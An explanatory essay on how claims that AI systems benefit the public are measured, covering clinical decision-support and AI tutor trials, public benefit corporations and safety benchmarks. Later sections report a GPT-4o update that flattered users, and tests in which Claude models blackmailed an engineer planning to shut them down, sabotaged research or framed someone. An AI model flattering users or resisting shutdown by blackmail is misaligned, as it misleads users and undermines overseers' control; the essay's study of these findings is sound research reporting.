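Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for one, see most of the patients, often without a doctor to consult. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check clinicians' notes during each visit, though the clinicians still make every decision. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can ignore, and a red pop-up marks a serious one, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

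In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared the two halves over 39,849 visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. (The paper's breakdown adds up to 39,579, probably because of two swapped digits.) A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. By their ratings, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

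Of the 57 clinicians who had the tool, only 36 answered a survey about it, and all 36 said it had improved their care. But when Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8 percent of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40 percent of visits.

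OpenAI paid for the Penda Health study, chose the doctors who rated the records and took part in the analysis. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) led with the fall in errors but also gave the result for patients and said a further trial was under way. The headline claimed only what the study had found, so this was not impact washing.

However, the doctors could judge only what clinicians had written down, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't record the answer would look careless, even though the patient had received the same care. Errors fell most, by 32 percent, in taking the patient's history, where this problem is probably greatest. But clinicians with the tool also prescribed the wrong drugs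 less often, which is harder to explain by longer notes.

Penda had also turned one of the tool's signals into a target. Managers tracked the share of each clinician's visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. Among clinicians with the tool, the share fell from 35–40 percent to about 20 percent. It stayed near 40 percent among those without the tool, whose notes the software checked without showing them alerts. A clinician could clear an alert by changing the treatment, or sometimes just by adding a line to the notes.

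The doctors' ratings improved over the same weeks, so clinicians were probably not just clearing alerts, but the doctors were reading the same notes. When two newer OpenAI models rated the records in place of the doctors, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was between 19 and 22 percent, up from 13 percent. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason, since the clinicians had in effect been writing for a similar model.

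### The trial of patient outcomes

In April 2025, four days after that study ended, a stricter trial began in the same network. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, as reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, the global health charity PATH sponsored it, and researchers from Kenya and Britain ran it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial.

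This evaluation was much more independent than the first, though some of the researchers still had an interest in the result. Two hold stock options in Penda. According to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the senior author, PATH's Bilal Mateen, is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back still ill, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family doctors judged the reported events. Neither group knew which patients had seen a clinician who had the tool.

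| Result | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Feverish patients who received correct antibiotic treatment | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| Median satisfaction score | 4 | 4 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the tool again improved the records. When the family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnoses, for their treatment plans and for the completeness of their notes.

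Failures were slightly more common with the tool, but after statistical adjustment the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with it (95 percent confidence interval, 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher). The two groups of clinicians were spread differently across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585.

This can reverse a comparison. Suppose the tool cuts failures from 3 to 2.4 percent at a clinic with sicker patients, and from 1 to 0.8 percent at a clinic with healthier ones. If clinicians with the tool see 3,000 patients at the first clinic and 1,000 at the second, they have 80 failures (72 + 8). If clinicians without the tool see 1,000 and 3,000, they have 60 (30 + 30). The tool looks harmful overall, although it helped at both clinics.

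The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but readers need to know about it. NPR reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, although the number of failures had not fallen.

### Why 9,000 patients were too few

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Only about 2 percent of the patients in the comparison group had a treatment failure, so even a useful tool could prevent very few. A standard formula gives the approximate number of patients a trial needs in each group:

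n = 1.5 × 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 7.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance. The 1.5 is the trial's own allowance for the fact that patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. With a failure rate of 2 percent without the tool, the formula gives these totals for the two groups together:

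| Failure rate with the tool | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | about 7,000 |
| 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| 1.8% | about 220,000 |

The researchers planned for the first row and enrolled some extra patients. They could expect to detect the tool's effect only if it halved treatment failures, which was ambitious for a tool that had cut treatment errors by 13 percent in the earlier study. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer than treatment failures, and statisticians hired by PATH estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

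The result still rules out a large benefit, at least in clinics like these. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 13 fewer to 1 more. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000. If the best estimate is right, each failure prevented cost about $8, not counting computers, training and clinicians' time. A clinic might reasonably adopt the tool at that cost, since the trial found no sign of harm, though it was too small to rule out rare harms. But the clinic could not yet claim that the tool had made its patients healthier.

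The tool may also be able to do more than the trial showed. Penda already audits its clinicians and keeps digital records, so a worse-run clinic might have more to gain. Clinicians in the comparison group may have learned from the tool during the earlier study, or from colleagues who had it.

### When a process measure has to stand in

A process measure measures the quality of the work itself, such as whether a diagnosis is correct or a record is complete. Mateen called the trial's findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

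When process measures improve but bad outcomes are too rare to compare, a funder that insists on proof from patient outcomes may reject many useful tools, because few trials can be large enough to provide it. If the funder accepts better records instead, it may pay for tools that improve nothing else, and clinics would soon learn that it rewards better records.

A process measure is a good substitute for an outcome measure if other research has shown that the process leads to the outcome, as with vaccination. At Penda, one weak point in this link was whether clinicians followed the advice. The family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20 percent of cases and partly in another 57 percent, and the reviewers thought 72 percent of the clinicians' responses were unjustified.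 Much of the possible benefit was apparently lost because clinicians often didn't fully act on the alerts.

Evaluators could choose process measures closer to the patient, such as whether a clinician tested for malaria before prescribing malaria drugs. The trial recorded this, but only 59 patients received such drugs. Researchers elsewhere have sent trained actors to clinics to present a fixed set of symptoms, which tests what clinicians do instead of what they write.

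Patients' opinions are less useful here. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (8 percent versus 12 percent), perhaps because they had wanted the drugs.

A much larger trial may also be more practical than it sounds. Penda's clinics handle 400,000 visits a year, so 100,000 visits would take about three months. The expensive part is asking each patient for consent and phoning them afterwards. A health system that could link clinic visits to hospital records would avoid most of the phone calls, and a programme as large as Horizon1000 would have enough patients.

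Some benefits would still take years to appear. One Penda clinician told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a defect. A check after 14 days would probably have missed the value of that diagnosis.

### AI tutors in three settings

Learning is easier to measure than recovery from illness because every student can take a test. Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported conflicting results in 2026. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary.

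| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates, taught by 30 instructors |
| Use of the AI | Teachers built half of their maths lessons around it | Pupils could ask it for help during practice | Students could open it on the course website |
| Outcome | Maths test from an outside company | School district's regular maths test | Final course grade |
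| Who ran the trial | Google and its partner Fab AI | University of Toronto economist and a consultant | The university that built the tool |
| Effect on learning, in standard deviations | +0.26 after eight weeks | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | −0.37 among sections of the same course |

The amount of use varied widely. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes lessons in which the teacher set the goal, pupils worked in pairs with the AI, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Classes used the AI for about 15 hours on average over the trial, more than Google had asked for.

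Schools in Tennessee provided the AI tutor Khanmigo, part of the practice website Khan Academy, during required remedial lessons. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found in *One Click Away* that 96 percent of pupils tried it at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but most students don't use it that way.

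In Sierra Leone, the comparison classes had ordinary lessons without the tablets and computers, so the gain of 0.26 could come from the AI, the devices, the lesson plans or their novelty. A third group with the same devices and ordinary maths software would have helped separate these effects, as the plain grants did in the Nigerian trial of payments to clinics. The Tennessee trial had no such group either, but Oreopoulos and Low found that their result was about the same as earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI, so most of the gain probably came from the practice rather than the AI tutor.

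The Sierra Leone result is still encouraging. It is enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile, and qualified teachers are scarce there. Google converts it into 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, but this is mainly because pupils in poorer countries typically progress so slowly in a year. The confidence interval is also wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. By the report's own estimate, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only

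0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06 standard deviations

which is similar to the gain in Tennessee, where all the pupils were behind.

### The disputed result in Maryland

Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, found the opposite of what the tool's developer would have hoped. According to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, the university's provost, a co-author, had asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. Publishing an unfavourable result about one's own product is good evidence of honesty, but the estimate could still be wrong.

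Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the effect is too large to believe, because only about 15 percent of students with access ever opened the assistant. If the whole effect came from those who did, the average loss for each of them would be

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

which would take a typical student to about the bottom 1 percent of the class. The assistant must have affected students who never used it, or something else lowered the grades. Instructors may have changed how they taught, or students may have taken its presence as permission to use other chatbots. With only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could also produce a large gap. The estimate for all courses, a loss of 0.29, was not significant at the usual level.

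Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students toward answers instead of supplying them, so the trial is a poor test of AI tutoring. It does fairly test what many universities are doing, which is to turn on a chatbot and send instructors some guidance.

A more recent trial involved instructors more and had better results. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own AI tools, and learning rose by an estimated 0.32 standard deviations. The researchers measured learning mostly with supervised paper exams that students took without AI. These exams are a better measure than final grades, which usually include homework that students in any class could have given to a chatbot.

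AI tutors may work when teachers organise their use, but differences between the trials in country, age, subject and the quality of ordinary teaching could also explain the results. The developer's own trial found a large gain and the independent one a small gain, which may reflect bias. Google took precautions against this by publishing its analysis plan in advance and paying an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. It is running a series of such trials in several countries, and readers will be able to check whether it publishes the disappointing ones.

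Developers also choose which estimate to emphasise. Khan Academy did not design or run the Tennessee trial, though it helped arrange the partnership with the school district and supplied data from its website. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organisation's founder, Sal Khan, chose to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, the implied effect of a full year of active participation, and explained the adjustment. But the average gain for pupils whom the schools assigned to the programme was about half that. Neither figure isolates the effect of the AI.

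### Time saved, in theory and on the clock

AI tools for teachers are mostly promoted as a way to save time. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which pupils found AI-assisted classes less interesting and felt less motivated to learn. A survey of teachers would record the time saved but miss the effect on pupils.

Sometimes the saving itself is an illusion. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer with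 AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the three figures are

Expected: 76 minutes

Remembered: 80 minutes

Measured: 119 minutes

The 16 programmers were unusual in knowing their projects thoroughly, which left them less to gain from help, and they used tools from early 2025. The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects programmers today. The gap between what the programmers remembered and what the trial measured matters more, because most claims about time saved rely on people's impressions.

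In METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, but neither result was statistically significant. METR considered the figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and these were probably the tasks where it helped most. When people refuse to work without a tool, researchers lose the comparison they need to measure its benefit. Their refusal suggests that the tool is useful but doesn't measure how much it helps.

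The British government's trials of Microsoft's Copilot relied more on users' impressions. In 2025 the Government Digital Service reported that 20,000 civil servants had used the assistant for three months and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade reported 72 percent satisfaction in its own smaller trial, and also watched some of its staff do set tasks. Staff with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than those without it, but saved very little time on emails. They made slides faster but less accurately, and were slower and less accurate at analysing data in spreadsheets.

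The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, but it had collected little data on the question and could collect more. If 1,000 people really save 26 minutes a day, together they save about 433 hours, the daily work of nearly 60 full-time staff. A saving that large should eventually show up, perhaps in more letters answered or less overtime.

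## What it means to say an AI system serves the public interest

If the British civil service proved that Copilot saves each user 26 minutes a day, it would know that Copilot helps its staff. Whether Copilot is good for the country also depends on what staff do with the time, what the licences cost, and how citizens fare when a machine drafts the replies to their letters. Companies often ignore this difference when they call a system "aligned" or "beneficial". Those words can mean that the system does what its user wants, behaves as its developer specified, or serves the public. The invented examples below show how a system can do one of these without doing the others.

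| What the chatbot does | Does what the user wants | Follows the developer's rules | Serves the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to write 500 fake reviews for a restaurant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tells a user that a reckless business plan is brilliant | Yes | No | No |
| Helps thousands of residents write objections to a block of flats, and the planning office falls a year behind | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
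| Breaks a rule against giving medicine doses and tells a parent the right one | Yes | No | Yes |

Users can say whether they got what they wanted, and anyone can compare a system's replies with the document in which its developer sets out the intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Checking whether a system serves the public is harder, partly because the public includes people who never use it. Suppose a system helps residents block a plan for new flats. The residents have every right to object, but the people who would have lived in the flats lose out. The system probably hasn't served the public in this case, though a reader who thinks the town is already too crowded might well disagree.

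### Who defines the public interest

Suppose a town uses AI to redraw its bus routes. Each day 10,000 commuters save 3 minutes, while 200 villagers lose their direct bus and travel for 40 minutes longer. The daily total is

10,000 × 3 − 200 × 40 = 22,000 minutes saved

By this measure the town gains. But some of the villagers may have no other way to reach a hospital, and nobody asked them.

In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) acknowledge that there is no generally accepted definition of the public interest. They follow political theorists such as Barry Bozeman, who argue that people have to work out what is in the public interest for each issue, through fair and open procedures and within shared norms such as justice. The public may be a village, a country or the whole European Union. On this view, the bus plan could not be in the public interest unless the villagers had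 a real say in it, no matter how much time it saved.

A fair procedure can still produce a bad decision, and people with more free time tend to have more influence at meetings. But the theory explains why a company cannot decide on its own that its product serves the public, and it gives outsiders something to check. Earlier research by Züger and others turned the theory into five requirements for an AI project. Its owners should publicly justify choosing AI over the alternatives, promote equality, let affected people influence the design, meet technical standards, and allow outsiders to test whether the system works as intended.

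### The Impact-AI method

Züger and colleagues worked with two campaigning organisations, Greenpeace Germany and Economy for the Common Good, to build an audit method based on these ideas, called Impact-AI. They designed it for projects that claim to do good, though auditors can use it on others. It also covers sustainability, because people alive today can gain at the expense of later generations.

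The auditors read what the project has published, request its funding details and technical documents, and talk to independent experts in the field. They then hold at least four interviews, two with someone who leads the organisation and two with someone who leads the technical work. The interviews cover 68 topics and 218 questions, including whether the project considered solving its problem without AI, which outcomes it has achieved, and what part the AI played in them. If the auditors think it necessary, they also interview users and people the system affects. They then rate the project on 32 criteria, using a five-colour scale from green to red.

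A count of users would show none of this. In the bus example, an auditor would ask who took part in the decision and whether anyone foresaw the effect on the villages. Open questions like these are also harder to game than a fixed indicator, because a project's leaders cannot raise a score just by producing more of something.

The method is weaker as a measure of impact. Only one of the 32 criteria directly concerns whether convincing evidence shows that the project achieved its intended outcomes, and none requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. The core interviews are with people who run the project and have reason to describe it favourably. Several criteria reward the description itself. For instance, a project can satisfy the accessibility criterion if it "convincingly" describes its efforts. Some questions are also leading, such as whether AI systems built on "exploitative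 working conditions" could ever be in the public interest.

Züger and colleagues say their method cannot verify that a project serves the public interest. The audit does not award a label or check legal compliance. They had completed two audits when they submitted the paper and planned 15 over the whole project. In October 2026 HIIG, the Berlin institute that runs the project, was inviting organisations to apply for a free outside assessment. Participation is voluntary, and projects with something to hide are unlikely to apply, so the audited ones will probably look better than the field as a whole.

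### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that commits them, on paper, to more than profit. Such a company names a public benefit in its founding certificate. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance that benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

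At least every two years, a Delaware public benefit corporation must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board therefore sets the goals, chooses how to measure them and judges the results, and nobody outside the company has to check any of it. A company may commit in its own rules to publishing the statement or obtaining third-party certification, but the law requires neither. Other American states typically require a public report every year, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*.

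An AI company's board, like a charity without a standardized metric, can pick whichever measure makes the company look best. There is a reasonable case for allowing this, since no accepted measure of the long-term benefit of humanity exists and a law that imposed one would probably distort the work. But a company can also change the benefit it commits to. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's 2021 certificate used the phrase "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". That wording and the later version may not differ much in practice, and it is hard to see what evidence would show that a company had failed at either.

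The public has no legal way to enforce the balance, because directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit and only stockholders can sue. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In a company worth $1 trillion, 2 percent would be $20 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. A court will also accept the directors' decision if it was informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

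A case decided in July 2026 tested that protection. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes how MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, accepted a rescue that raised two lenders' stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors should have sought the best price. The court dismissed the claim, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to put price above everything else, even when control changes hands. The ruling protects directors who turn down money for the sake of a mission, but it also protects those who weigh the mission and decide against it. Nobody in the case argued that the company had neglected the public.

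Anthropic has written that its legal form gives its board useful latitude but was not enough by itself, so it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the trust elects three of the seven directors, and other stockholders elect three, with the founders holding 50.1 percent of that vote. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, concluded that the trust can hold the company to its mission only up to a point. Gadinis also expects the stock market to help, because investors and journalists will ask a listed company more questions. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and a statement sent to every stockholder will in practice be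 hard to keep private.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit, and state attorneys general oversee nonprofits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before OpenAI restructured in October 2025. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign group Not For Private Gain still regards the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but calls the terms a substantial improvement, above all the rule that directors must put the mission ahead of stockholders in safety and security decisions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a product. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the newspaper that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

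These arrangements affect who may decide and what they may consider. A board that rejects a profitable but harmful product has done something valuable, and the legal form protects that decision. But none of them produces an estimate of whether people are better off.

### Training on the indicator

A charity can pursue an indicator only through its staff, who get tired, have consciences and notice when the work no longer makes sense, whereas a developer can train an AI system on the indicator directly. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives a model a prompt, collects several replies, scores them with reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns to produce whatever the signals reward, including things nobody meant to reward.

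OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, is the best-documented example in a consumer product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines many signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are often informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

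A small shift in weights can have a large effect. Suppose a user shows the model a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval has weight w and quality has the rest, the total scores are

Honest: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

Flattering: 5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

The flattering reply scores higher once the weight w exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. At a weight of 0.40, training favours the honest reply, which scores 6.8 against 6.6 for the flattering one. At 0.45 it favours the flattering reply, which scores 6.8 against 6.65. Several changes that each look harmless can therefore combine to make training favour flattery, which is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened. The company called this an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

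The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, and it gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease. The update thus did well on what users wanted, at least as their ratings measured it, but failed to meet OpenAI's own Model Spec, which discourages flattery.

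The episode also differed from gaming in aid programmes in its speed and scale. Clinics in Burkina Faso falsified their registers one at a time, while OpenAI released its update to everyone within two days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. But a central system can also be corrected faster than any health ministry could correct thousands of clinics. OpenAI saw the problem by the Sunday, changed the model's instructions that night and restored the old version in about another day.

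### Training on the test

Developers also train models to pass tests of good behaviour, and these tests can stop being informative even when nobody intends to cheat. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model a strong goal in a fictional scenario and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude 4 models sometimes chose the unethical option.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. The table shows the rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

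| Training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None of the extra training | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times the data | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user on the user's own dilemma | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the advice conversations, in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks it through, took one twenty-eighth as much data and resembled the test far less. On a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misconduct, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its product Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar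 situations far more often than later models.

Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. The job-training charity would create the same problem if it coached its trainees for the one interview that the funder observes. The researchers do think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as a specific trick that bypasses a model's safeguards.

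Explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to have made the difference. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice conversations to fit its constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably, none of which resembled the test, reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

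These are Anthropic's results on its own models. The separate audit is also an indicator, so it would presumably fail in the same way if developers tuned their training against it for long enough. The experiments also test only whether a model follows principles its developer wrote. Even if a model always followed Anthropic's constitution, outsiders could still disagree about whether the constitution serves the public.

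### Safety scores that track general ability

A safety score can also improve without any safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues ran dozens of models through standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one score for general ability. They then measured how closely many safety benchmarks correlated with that score. Several correlated very strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Tests of social bias correlated much less. More capable models also had more knowledge useful for building weapons, so on that measure they were more dangerous.

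The paper's title refers to presenting ordinary progress as progress on safety, a familiar problem when there is no baseline. Suppose a company's old model scores 60 on a safety test, its new one scores 82, and models as capable as the new one typically score 80. The company can truthfully report a gain of 22 points, but general ability could explain about 20 of them.

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with models' general ability. A model that knows more medicine gives fewer dangerous answers, which benefits patients whatever the cause. The correlation can also understate the effect of safety work, because the companies with the most capable models often do the most safety training, and some of the apparent effect of ability may come from that training. The correlation matters mostly for deciding what to fund, since money spent on raising a score has little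 impact if the score will rise anyway as models improve.

Better-designed tests can separate honesty from accuracy, as Ren and others showed in 2025 with the MASK benchmark. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else, so a model that is simply mistaken does not count as lying. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, a difference that an ordinary test of truthfulness would have hidden.

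### Benchmarks of human wellbeing

Some newer tests aim directly at whether AI is good for people. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo introduced in 2025, scores replies on seven dimensions, including health, relationships, finances, character, and faith and spirituality. None of the 28 models in the first round did acceptably on all seven, and the best scored 72 out of 100. The benchmark combines the dimensions with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a model scored 80 on six dimensions and 20 on faith, its ordinary average would be 71, but its geometric mean would be

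(80⁶ × 20)^(1/7) ≈ 66

Gloo, which sells technology to churches, unsurprisingly includes faith as a dimension of a good life, and many people would agree. Others would leave it out and could rank the same models differently. The choice of dimensions reflects a view about the public interest that readers can't see from the final score alone.

HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released in late 2025, tested popular models on 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight, and repeated them with different instructions. Models did better when told to put the user's wellbeing first, but most turned harmful when told to disregard it. This is useful to know because businesses that build products on these models write such instructions.

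Both benchmarks use AI models to mark the answers and, like HealthBench, rate replies rather than their effects on people. Even a kind and sensible reply could harm the teenager if it replaces a conversation with a parent. Measuring wellbeing means following users over time. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people in a four-week trial. Those who used the chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, which is needed to tell how using one affects wellbeing.

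### The developers' case for testing

Developers can reply that a trial of wellbeing takes months, while a decision to release takes days. Tests are fast enough to inform that decision, and the GPT-4o update is a good argument for having more of them. Even a crude test for flattery would have given OpenAI a number to go with its testers' unease. OpenAI reached the same conclusion and added such a test to its launch process. It argues that stating how a model should behave is not enough without strong evaluations to back it up.

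Tests also help developers find, understand and fix faults. The blackmail scenarios were artificial, but they led Kutasov and colleagues to a real gap in Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat and included very few examples of how to behave when the model could use tools and act by itself. Adding descriptions of tools to the old training exercises, without changing what users asked for, substantially reduced the misbehaviour. The test was most useful there for finding out what was wrong, before anyone trained on it.

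OpenAI has also promised to block a launch over concerns it cannot measure precisely, even when users like the new model. Keeping that promise will hurt the company most when a rival is about to release something better.

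## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which safeguards work

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has kept a promise like that, and donors are in much the same position with charities. This suggests an argument from aid to AI:

1. People who claim that an AI system is beneficial gain when others believe them.
2. Most of their evidence consists of indicators, such as test scores and user totals.
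3. Indicators tend to come apart from their goals when people gain by raising them.
4. The audience for the claims cannot easily see when this has happened.
5. The audience should therefore discount such claims until someone independent has checked them.

Discounting a claim does not mean rejecting it. Suppose half of all new clinic tools help patients. The makers of 90 percent of the useful tools say that their tool helps, and so do the makers of 60 percent of the useless ones. A buyer who hears the claim should put the chance that the tool helps at

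(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

which is only a little above the 50 percent the buyer started with. Suppose an independent trial would come out positive for 80 percent of useful tools and 5 percent of useless ones. A positive trial then raises the chance to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 96%

These figures are invented. How much a real buyer should discount a claim depends on how far AI resembles aid.

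### Where AI differs from aid

AI companies gain from benefit claims, which attract customers, investors and friendlier regulators, but some also gain by being useful. Unlike a family that receives a bad bed net from a charity, a programmer who pays for a coding assistant can cancel, so the company's revenue is a rough check on its claim. Like continued use, this check fails when someone else chooses the tool or when users like something that is bad for them.

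The evidence on AI could also be better than the evidence on aid. Clinic staff in Burkina Faso wrote their registers by hand and could fill them in whenever they liked. AI software can record the time of every exchange, including when a nurse opens a tool after the patient has gone home. A developer can also create a comparison group at almost no cost by switching on a feature for a random half of its users, while a charity would have to pay for one. An AI company that offers only user totals therefore has less excuse than a charity that counts latrines. However, the company's logs contain private conversations that it has good reason not to share with outsiders, and they don't show health outcomes such as whether a child's fever went down.

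AI does not make indicators any harder to game. Developers can train a system directly on an indicator, and a general chatbot has so many uses that any one indicator will miss most of them. No single count can measure help with tax forms, essays and grief as closely as the number of people given three vaccine doses measures progress towards a vaccination programme's goal. AI products also change quickly, so a link between test scores and patients' health that held for last year's model may not hold for this year's.

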